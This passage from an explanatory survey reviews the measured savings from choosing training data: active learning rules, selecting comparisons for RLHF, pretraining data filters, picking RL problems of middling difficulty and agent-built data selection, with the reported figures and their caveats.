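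When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, much of its gap with the active agent disappeared, and at 50% the gap was gone. The amount of recorded data also matters. In most of these experiments, the passive agent drew on only the latest million steps at any time. Earlier researchers had obtained strong results from passive learning on full records of 200 million steps, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the larger datasets explain those better results.

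*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found the same gap in Atari games and observed that the passive network represented the game with fewer independent features. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, a more recent system that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Across 31 tasks in simulated robotics and simple games, passive agents usually did worse, though some learned faster at first because they had successful recordings from the start.

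In DreamerV3, the policy can exploit mistakes in the learned model. An active agent soon discovers that a promising plan fails in reality and corrects the model, but a passive agent keeps practising the plan. In one maze, a passive agent trained on the same recordings as the active agent failed to reach the goal. The places on its route appeared a median of 54.5 times in the recordings, compared with 650 for those on the active agent's final route.

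Chen and colleagues found that passive agents did even worse when they learned only from recordings of the second half of the active agent's training, when it was more skilled. Recordings of exploration helped, but on difficult tasks they contained too much irrelevant behaviour, and a mixture of exploration and purposeful play worked better. These agents learned from rewards and a model instead of copying an expert, so the result doesn't show that expert recordings are bad for imitation.

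Passive agents recovered most of the lost performance when they collected new data only in unfamiliar situations. The new data amounted to about 6% of the original recordings. The agents needed more interaction than this, because Chen and colleagues also ran four test episodes every 5,000 steps to detect unfamiliar situations, or 800 episodes over a million steps.

### Playing beyond human records

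A learner may need states that no expert has recorded, as in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, which is called *self-play*. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000.

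Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later tended to play variations that professionals hadn't known. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

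Self-play helps because the program's opponent improves along with it. Each new strategy leads to positions the program must learn to answer, and human records contain few of these positions once both sides play better than people. But comparing self-play with learning from human games doesn't isolate the value of choosing data. AlphaGo Zero played about 30 times as many games as the human collection contained, and a search through possible continuations gave it better moves to learn from than its network would have chosen alone. The games also required only computing time, because the rules of Go are fully known and a computer can simulate the game exactly, whereas a robot or a drug company has no such simulator.

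A program that has played millions of games against itself can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, and its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones whose safety KataGo misjudged. Human players could also learn this strategy and win with it.

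## Measured gains from choosing labels and comparisons

A Go program can determine who won a game, but people still have to label most messages, medical scans and chatbot responses. The labels now usually train a neural network. Nobody can list all the rules that a large network could still learn, or find the examples those rules would label differently. Developers therefore rank unlabelled examples by scores that take little computation, and only experiments can show whether a score reduces the number of labels needed.

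### Scores for choosing examples

Nearly all of these methods run the loop described in *k-Volume* (Tron, Celisse and colleagues, 2026). People label a small first batch, and the network trains on it. A program then scores every remaining example, sends the highest-scoring ones to people for labeling, and retrains the network with the new labels. The loop repeats until the budget runs out. Labels come in batches because retraining a large network after every label would take too long.

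*Uncertainty* rules pick the examples on which the network is least confident. If p_j is the network's probability that an example belongs to category j, three common scores are

least confidence: 1 − (highest p_j)

margin: (second-highest p_j) − (highest p_j)

entropy: −Σ p_j ln p_j

These measures of uncertainty can disagree about which example to label. Suppose a filter sorts mail into personal messages, newsletters and spam. It gives one message probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another 50%, 25% and 25%. Least confidence scores both at 0.5. The margin rule picks the first message because its top two categories are only 5 points apart. The entropy rule picks the second, which has an entropy of 1.04, compared with 0.86 for the first.

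*Diversity* rules select examples unlike those already labelled. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest labelled example, usually measured between the network's internal representations of the two. CoreSet chooses examples so that every other example has a labelled one nearby. TypiClust also spreads out its choices, but does so by grouping the pool into clusters and picking the most typical member of a cluster, the one closest on average to its neighbours.

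*Expected change* measures how much a label would alter the model. The program calculates the size of the training step that each possible label would cause, then averages them, weighted by how probable the model thinks each label is. For a linear filter that gives a message with word counts x a probability p of being spam, the average is 2p(1 − p) times the length of the vector x. The score is highest when p is 50%, but for a given p it also doubles if every word count doubles. A method called BADGE adds diversity by picking examples whose training steps would be large and point in different directions.

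*Disagreement* rules train several networks, or several output layers on one network, and compare their predictions. Suppose the average prediction for a message is 50% spam. If every network predicts 50%, the message may be so ambiguous that a label won't resolve the uncertainty. If half predict 5% and half 95%, a label will be strong evidence against one half. Uncertainty scores based on the average are the same in both cases. A score called BALD subtracts the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction, which gives 0 bits in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

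### Doubts about the gains, 2019 to 2023

Papers that introduced rules for choosing which examples to label usually reported that the rules reduced the number of labels needed, but independent comparisons often found smaller savings. In 2019 David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace found that the gains did not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. Examples chosen with one model were also not consistently better than randomly chosen examples for training a different model. The same year, Sudhanshu Mittal and colleagues showed that image classifiers improved greatly when they also learned from unlabelled images, but that active learning then barely beat random selection. Prateek Munjal and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gain over random selection was inconsistent even under identical conditions.

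Later comparisons differed on which method was best. According to *BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), Carsten Lüth and colleagues found in a standardised test that BADGE generally did best, while Werner and colleagues found the margin rule most consistent across images, text and tables. Part of the confusion came from the baseline, random choice. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for wildlife data, cites a finding that the baseline's reported performance varies by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, which is more than most of the gains in question.

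### Results with pretrained networks

Developers now usually start from a network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images or text. Huseljic and colleagues tested this situation on ten image data sets with between 10 and 1,000 categories. They kept a pretrained network called DINOv2 fixed and trained only a final layer, adding 20 batches of labels to a random first batch. Averaging their results over the ten data sets gives these accuracies for each third of the process:

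| Rule | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.4% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| CoreSet | 59.0% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| Margin | 62.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| BADGE | 62.5% | 81.1% | 83.8% |
| TypiClust | 65.1% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| BAIT | 66.1% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| Oracle | 69.8% | 83.6% | 85.4% |

BAIT picks the batch that should best determine the final layer's weights for the whole pool. It is about as accurate in the middle third of labelling as random choice is in the last third, when the learner has on average about 1.6 times as many labels. BAIT therefore reduces the number of labels needed by roughly that factor, a little more on four of the data sets and less on the other six. At these error rates, the factor of 1/ν for noisy labels would be five or six.

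The oracle is a research tool that no developer could use, because it looks up the true labels before choosing which images to label. It generates 100 candidate batches with ten different rules and keeps the batch that most improves accuracy on the test images. Even with those labels, its final accuracy is only 3.5 points above that of random choice, though Huseljic and colleagues warn that the oracle is not an upper limit on what selection can achieve.

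TypiClust chooses which examples to label without using any labels. Since the pretrained network stays fixed, someone could list all of its choices before labeling begins. In the first third, it still gains 5.7 points of accuracy over random choice, while BAIT gains 6.7. In the last third, it gains only 0.6 points, while BAIT gains 2.2. By this comparison, using the labels to guide later choices adds about one point of accuracy early on and one and a half later.

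Results on text are similar. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, tested ten tasks with features from seven pretrained language models. Choosing the first batch with TypiClust helped up to about 300 labels, after which choosing it at random did about as well. The benefit was clear for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and marginal on a task with two categories. No selection rule was best throughout, and CoreSet was worse than random choice for the first batch.

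In *nnActive* (2025), Lüth, Traub and colleagues trained more than 7,500 networks to test active learning on medical scans, a promising use because experts have to outline organs and tumours in three dimensions. Every active rule beat choosing patches purely at random, which wastes many labels because most of a scan is background. But no active rule reliably beat random choice when a set share of the random patches had to contain something to outline.

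*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), from the same group, introduces a selection rule that starts from entropy scores and spreads two-thirds of each batch evenly over the categories that the network predicts. The rule also adds random noise to the scores, with less in later rounds, so that early batches are more varied. Across 24 settings, it was the only active method that generally beat the improved random baselines, and it also worked on four new data sets without tuning.

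### Why the gains are small

Pretraining leaves little room for better choices to save labels. A pretrained network already places similar images close together, so a few labels are enough to classify most of the images in a category, however the developer picks them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, random choice averaged 71% accuracy while the learner had no more than about 80 labels, and 89% over roughly the next 70.

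Many scores also rank outliers highly. The network may be uncertain about an image because it is blurred or shows two things at once, and labelling it then does little to improve predictions on other images. Expected change favours unusually long messages, and distance to the nearest labelled example favours the most isolated examples. Choosing batches by uncertainty has another problem, because the hundred most uncertain examples may be near-copies of one another.

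Tron and colleagues reduce these problems by drawing examples at random, with each example's chance proportional to the volume of the smallest ball around it that contains its four nearest neighbours. Isolated examples are therefore more likely to be drawn than those in crowded regions. They prove that with enough data, and a number of neighbours that grows suitably with it, this amounts to sampling evenly across the range of the data, however common each kind of example is. In their experiments the method was always among the best, while other methods sometimes failed badly.

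The best rule also changes as labels accumulate. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Choosing typical examples worked best up to about 5,000 labels, where TypiClust had an advantage of about two points. Rules that spread labels over the data did best between about 5,000 and 25,000 labels, and uncertainty rules did best after that. A network's confidence is a poor guide early on because it has been trained on so few labels. With pretraining, these changes happen at smaller label budgets, but a developer doesn't know in advance when they will happen.

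People often keep using labels after replacing the model that was used to select them, so the finding by Lowell and colleagues matters in practice. A company that replaces its network every year may find that labels selected with last year's network train the new one no better than labels for randomly chosen examples would. Huseljic and colleagues also found that some selection rules came close to the oracle with one pretrained network but fell much further behind it with another.

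Finally, a developer can't test which rule works best on a new task without paying for several sets of labels, which defeats the purpose of reducing labeling costs. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox". *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-technology researchers, found that uncertainty about the savings was still one of three main obstacles to adoption, as it had been in a survey more than 15 years earlier.

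### A few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000

Google has reported a far larger saving. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, wanted language models to recognise advertisements that break safety rules, such as clickbait. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
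2. A program clusters each group separately and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar advertisements with different labels.
4. Experts label those pairs, and the model trains on some of the answers before the next round.

Krause and Chang measured success by Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

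Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model that called every advertisement harmless would be right about 95% of the time on data that are 95% harmless, but its kappa would be 0. The table compares the agreement with experts of models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels and on 250 to 450 chosen expert labels:

| Model size | Task | Crowdsourced labels | Chosen expert labels |
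|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with 220 to 400 times fewer training examples. The smaller model only matched its earlier, weak performance. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

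The two datasets also differed in more than how their examples were chosen. The crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat the crowdsourced data reliably. About 40% of the chosen advertisements broke the rules, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones.

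A fair test of choosing would have compared it with having experts label a few hundred random advertisements. Choosing would probably have done better, because fewer than 1% of advertisements are clickbait and 400 random ones would contain fewer than four. But experts could also have labelled a random sample of the advertisements that the first model flagged, which would have supplied more clickbait without any search for confusing pairs. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the search added.

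### Choosing which responses to compare

Chatbots learn partly from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of collecting the choices for a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters:

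- **Offline:** collect every choice on responses from the original model, then train the reward model and finally the language model.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, retrain on all the choices so far and use the new language model to write the next responses.
- **Online:** adjust both models slightly after every 64 choices, so that new choices concern the current model's responses.
- **Information-directed:** do the same, but also select which two responses to compare.

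In the online method, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt and the program picks two at random. The information-directed method evaluates all 120 possible pairs. Its reward model has 100 extra output networks, each of which estimates the probability that one response will beat the other. The program selects the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.

One prompt asked whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so a choice between them reveals almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which answer people want.

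No people made choices in the experiment. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, gave the two responses rewards R₁ and R₂. A simulated person then chose the first with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

The same simulator compared the finished models' responses with the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. A model's *win rate* is the average probability that the simulator would choose its response over the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

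### How much of the tenfold gain comes from choosing pairs

The gain of more than tenfold combines the effects of continual updating and choosing informative pairs. The difference between the offline and online curves shows the first effect, and the difference between the online and information-directed curves shows the second. All three alternatives do much better than the offline method, including the two that compare random pairs, so choosing pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues conclude that each change brings a large gain, but they give a figure only for the combination.

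Some of the gain from continual updating also comes from better use of the same choices. The online methods train the language model on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model, while the offline method uses random pairs. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain amount of training, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to each reinforcement signal.

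Their paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with one million choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n choices, with separate values of a and b for each method. At n = a, the model wins half the time, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows as a power of n, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two b values minus one.

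A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The data are not enough to tell which is right at that scale, because the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment. Even if the formula holds, the gain grows as a power of n, not exponentially in the sense used in learning theory.

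According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons reported gains of two to five times on a much narrower range of prompts. Outsiders would find the new result hard to replicate because the prompts come from an internal collection and the researchers deliberately left some details out of the paper.

### A rival result

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that actively selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs on models with up to seven billion parameters. With active selection, each round also took about 20 times as long. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods worked online, so the results isolate the effect of selection.

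Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well. Their selection rule may also partly explain their result. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. The model can already predict the winner of such a pair, so the answer will often teach it little. The information-directed method instead selects pairs on which its estimates disagree. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result doesn't refute the gain that Asghari and colleagues report.

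Active selection did help one fragile model. When a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from random pairs with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed.

Oh and colleagues also found that win rates can be misleading. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger judge, but they used the same simulator to supply the training choices and to judge the final results, and they report no separate test of general ability.

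Choosing comparisons badly can leave a method collecting data that doesn't resolve its uncertainty. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour responses whose reward might turn out to be high. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. The method keeps producing the two poor responses because its estimates leave uncertain how they compare with the good one. But it compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about the good one.

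There is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about e^(r/β)/2 comparisons, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the penalty for departing from the original model. That is about 11,000 comparisons to learn about three responses if r/β is 10, and about 240 million if it is 20. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous version, and prove that the losses from exploration then grow only polynomially with r and the other quantities in the problem.

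## Measured gains from choosing training data for language models

Language models do most of their learning in *pretraining*, where they predict the next word of ordinary text. The text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label the data. A developer who chooses which text to train on therefore saves computation rather than labeling work.

Choosing data also takes computing, because a program has to score the candidates. If the score depends on how well the model predicts a document, the model has to process the document, which takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it. A developer who scores ten documents for each one used in training therefore uses about 4.3 times as much computing per training document as one who picks at random. The scoring saves computing only if the chosen documents are more than 4.3 times as useful as random ones.

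### A fixed quality filter

The cheapest approach is to score every document once, before training, with a program much simpler than the model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built such a filter for 240 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of web text:

1. Simple rules remove pages that are spam, repetitive or not in English, and another program removes near-duplicates.
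2. A small classifier learns to tell about 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. The good examples are answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply.
3. The classifier scores all remaining documents, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

About 3.8 trillion tokens remain, less than 2% of the original text. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, this classifier raised the average score on 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised it only to 28.6. The choice of good examples mattered even more. Models with seven billion parameters scored 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles.

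*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how much such filters reduce the computing needed for training. It ranks documents by their similarity to the training questions of ten standard benchmarks, and compares the results across more than 500 models. This ranking matched the accuracy of the filter by Li and colleagues with 1.8 times less computing, and that of the lightly filtered web text with 4.7 times less. The two figures suggest that the older filter needs about 2.6 times less computing than the lightly filtered text.

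Part of the newer method's gain is specific to the benchmarks it targets. On 39 other benchmarks, its model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained with the older filter.

### Scoring by what is learnable

A fixed filter gives a document the same score however much the model has already learned. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, use a score that changes during training. It depends on *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts an example:

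1. Train a reference model on a smaller, carefully chosen collection.
2. Draw a large batch of raw examples and calculate each one's loss under the reference model and under the model in training.
3. Subtract the reference model's loss from the other model's loss.
4. Train mainly on the examples with the largest differences, then draw a new batch.

Suppose a string of random characters has a loss of 5 under both the model in training and the reference model, while a clear explanation of photosynthesis has a loss of 4 under the model in training and 2 under the reference. Picking the text with the highest loss would choose the random characters, from which a model can learn nothing useful. Subtracting the reference model's loss gives 0 for the random characters and 2 for the explanation, so picking the largest difference would choose the explanation. Evans and colleagues report that picking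 by high loss alone tends to do more harm than good on large, noisy collections.

On models that match images with captions, the best version of the method equalled a standard model's performance with 9.9 times less computing, including the computing used for scoring. Processing many of the images at low resolution accounted for about a factor of two, so the full-resolution version used roughly five times less.

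The method also benefits from choosing the examples in a batch together, because these models learn to tell each caption from the others in its batch. An ordinary language model's loss on one document doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so the tenfold figure doesn't apply to text.

### A rater that learns from later performance

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, train a small network to judge which text will help. The rater has 50 million parameters and learns as follows:

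1. The rater gives each document in a batch a weight.
2. A language model with 400 million parameters takes two training steps, in which documents with more weight have more influence.
3. A program measures the language model's loss on held-out text.
4. It then works backwards through the two steps to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss, and adjusts the rater accordingly.

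After many rounds, developers can use the rater to discard low-scoring text before training other models. Discarding 75% worked best for the Pile, a barely filtered collection, and 10% worked best for C4, a cleaner one.

For models with a billion parameters, the rater saved up to 46.6% of the computing, after subtracting the computing used for scoring. On C4 the average improvement was slight, and on some measures the model trained on filtered data never matched the one trained on unfiltered data.

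The saving excludes the compute used to train the rater, which was 58.4% of the compute used to train one such model. A developer who trained only one model of that size would therefore use more compute with the rater than without it. In the best case, the rater yields a net saving once the developer trains a second model.

### Savings after counting the cost of selection

Selecting training data can reduce the number of tokens needed by much more than it reduces the total computation. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in further training of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, one billion selected tokens gave better results than ten billion unselected ones. That is a tenfold reduction in tokens, but once selection is included, the reduction is 5.7-fold in arithmetic operations and 3.9-fold in processor time.

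Researchers can also disagree about how much extra computing selection requires. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) chooses new text at every training step by estimating how much each candidate would improve the model's predictions on held-out text similar to benchmark questions. On GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this matched random selection with an eighth of the tokens, and Wang and colleagues report that it added 4.7% to the computing.

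In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) say that methods of this kind process every candidate as if training on it, so scoring takes more computing than the training itself. They instead use scores that ordinary training produces with almost no extra computing. They fit a simple linear formula to predict those scores from a fixed numerical summary of each document, then use it to rank new documents without running the language model on them. They put the extra computing at 5.6%.

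The formula did better than random selection and several earlier methods, including OPUS, on models with up to 720 million parameters. But when it chose from two to four times as much text as the model needed, a fixed score for similarity to the target questions did about as well. Updating the scores during training gave an advantage when the formula chose from at least 16 times as much text as the model needed.

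| Source | Model | Compared with | Reported saving | Selection cost included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | many sizes | lightly filtered text | 4.7 times | no |
| Evans and colleagues | images and captions | random choice | 9.9 times | scoring |
| Calian and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | unfiltered text | up to 1.9 times | scoring, but not training the rater |
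| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | random choice | 8 times, in tokens | no |
| *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* | 1.1 billion parameters | no selection | 3.9 times, in processor time | yes |

Some earlier savings disappeared when researchers compared methods using the same amount of computing. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested two methods that choose examples during training, one of which used the same difference in loss as Evans and colleagues. After 24 hours of computing, a BERT language model trained the ordinary way scored 78.3 on a set of language tasks, while models trained with the two methods scored 77.9 and 77.8.

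Kaddour and colleagues found two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Some comparisons counted training steps instead of time, although a step takes longer when it includes selecting data. Others measured ordinary training halfway through its run. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to almost zero by the end of training, and the model performs best only then. Ordinary training measured before that point therefore looks worse than a shorter run measured at its end.

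The figure from Calian and colleagues, by contrast, probably understates the saving, because they recorded when a model still in training on filtered text matched a baseline model that had finished training.

### The hope of beating power laws

A language model's error typically falls as a power of the amount of training data. If it falls as n^(−1/3), for example, halving the error takes eight times as much data. Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that choosing data could in theory make the error fall exponentially. Each halving would then take the same number of extra examples, as in bisection. The theory requires a ranking of the examples good enough to show which to discard at every data set size. In tests on image classifiers, error did fall faster than a power law.

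The largest theoretical gains come from keeping a small fraction of a large collection. According to *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), methods that score each example are generally unsuitable for this, because when they keep 30% or less of a data set, performance drops too much to beat the power law.

Filters for web text keep far less than 30% of it and still help, but they choose from a collection so large that the model needs only a small part of it. Their gains also look like constant factors, which are valuable but far from exponential. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* finds that savings over strong filters stay at about two- to threefold as computing grows a thousandfold.

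### Strict filters run out of text

A bigger training run needs more text, and a strict filter may not leave enough. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion tokens. Training on each token four times provides about 15 trillion, after which repetition helps less and less. A trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion by a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A looser filter would supply text that is worse but new to the model.

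The best filter therefore depends on the computing budget. In the benchmark-ranking experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already argued, from work on models of images and text, that developers should set the threshold according to the budget. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) found that the best number of times to repeat data also changes with model size. In one test of a model with 520 million parameters, cutting the repetitions from 16 to 8 improved the model and used fewer tokens.

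In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the extreme case of this argument, using no filter at all. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text with what remained after applying each of five filters, including the one by Li and colleagues. With little computing, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filters, but for the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of catching up with most of them.

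Large models could learn from documents with their words in random order. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", which is evidence that the two are related. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that look like good text to do real harm, but they found few on the web in a brief check.

They project that, for the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on text selected by a rule-based filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filtering still helps current models. The projection is uncertain because their largest sample was 1/24,000 of the full collection.

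This reverses the pattern in active learning theory, where the advantage of choosing data grows as the target gets stricter. The theory assumes an unlimited supply of examples, but a developer with enough computing power can use up the whole web.

### Problems of middling difficulty

After pretraining, developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for that problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

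Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The average reward is then p, a right answer lies 1 − p above it and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance of the reward is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Chance of solving the problem | Variance | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% |
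| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0% |

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the variance also gives a lower bound on how far training on a problem can move the model. The bound is highest when p is one half.

The possible saving depends on how many problems are useless because the model always or never solves them. If 70% of a collection is useless, skipping those problems with no extra work would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3.3. But finding them takes computation too, because the model has to attempt a problem before anyone knows how hard it is. *DARE* (2026) estimates each problem's difficulty and samples medium ones most often. It also includes some easy and hard problems, so that the model doesn't forget easy skills and keeps practising hard ones.

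The best problems to train on also change as the model improves. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a model with eight billion parameters kept removing problems that had become too easy. They also did this because the checking program's mistakes matter more on easy problems. If the model solves 99% of its problems and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, about half of the answers marked wrong are right.

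Choosing problems by criteria other than variance can also make sense. *Beyond Variance* (2026) pairs a hard problem that the model occasionally solves with an easy one that it occasionally fails. When the model solves a problem that it solves only 10% of the time, it earns a reward 0.9 above the average, so the success is a strong example of what to do. A rare failure on the easy problem is an equally strong example of what to avoid.

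The paper compared this pairing with choosing two problems by variance, using a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. With pairing, the model solved 22.2% of problems from a 2025 competition in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 16.8% with variance. On an easier competition, with 64 attempts per problem, it solved 97% with pairing and 94% with variance. Pairing therefore raised accuracy for the same number of problems per update, but these figures don't measure how much faster the model learned.

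### Models that write their own problems

A model can also write its own training problems, much as a learner with membership queries makes up its own examples. People struggled to label blurred digits halfway between a 5 and a 7, but when the problem is a valid program, a computer can run it and report the result.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one language model to both propose and solve programming tasks. The model earns a reward for proposing tasks that are difficult but still solvable, and a computer checks its answers by running code. The method needs no human-written problems, although the model already learned to write code in pretraining.

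Other systems rely on more outside help or on weaker checks. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one that generates questions from documents and another that uses labelled examples to guide its questions. Agent0 treats the model's most common answer as correct, which can reinforce mistakes the model makes consistently.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) removes human text from pretraining as well. Two models start with random weights. One writes programs that produce sequences of data, and the other learns to predict those sequences. The first earns rewards for sequences just beyond what the second can predict. Although neither model trains on natural data, the second gets better at predicting it with more computing, and the improvement follows a regular curve. The experiment is a proof of concept and doesn't show that such training can replace human text.

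### AI agents that assemble training sets

Gwern expected agents to help choose the data that AI systems learn from, and researchers have begun to test this. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave the task to agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent writes a program that selects documents by features such as length, topic and repetitiveness. A small language model trains on the selection, and the agent uses the result to improve its program. One search of 200 attempts takes about 130 hours of processor time.

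The agents chose from ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens that NVIDIA had already filtered and rebalanced. Meng and colleagues then used the two best programs, and several methods designed by people, to train models with 1.3 billion parameters. A lower prediction error and a higher task score are better:

| Selection method | Prediction error (bits per byte) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.7055 | 26.1 |
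| Filter by Li and colleagues, adapted | 0.7499 | 24.7 |
| Filter by how predictable the text is | 0.7267 | 25.4 |
| Optimised mixture of topics | 0.7124 | 25.7 |
| Agent's program, searching for low error | 0.7065 | 26.5 |
| Agent's program, searching for high task score | 0.7064 | 27.3 |

Both agents' programs beat all three human-designed methods, but so did random choice. NVIDIA's earlier filtering had probably removed most of the worst text, so further strict filtering mainly reduced variety. The agents' programs avoided this by taking a third to a half of their documents at random. The best one scored 1.2 points higher than random choice on the tasks, which is about as much as its score varied between repeated runs. Comparing prediction error favours random choice, because the test text came from the same collection.

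Agents can do more than filter data. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), they choose data sources for each skill and design ways to turn a model's wrong answers into corrected training examples.

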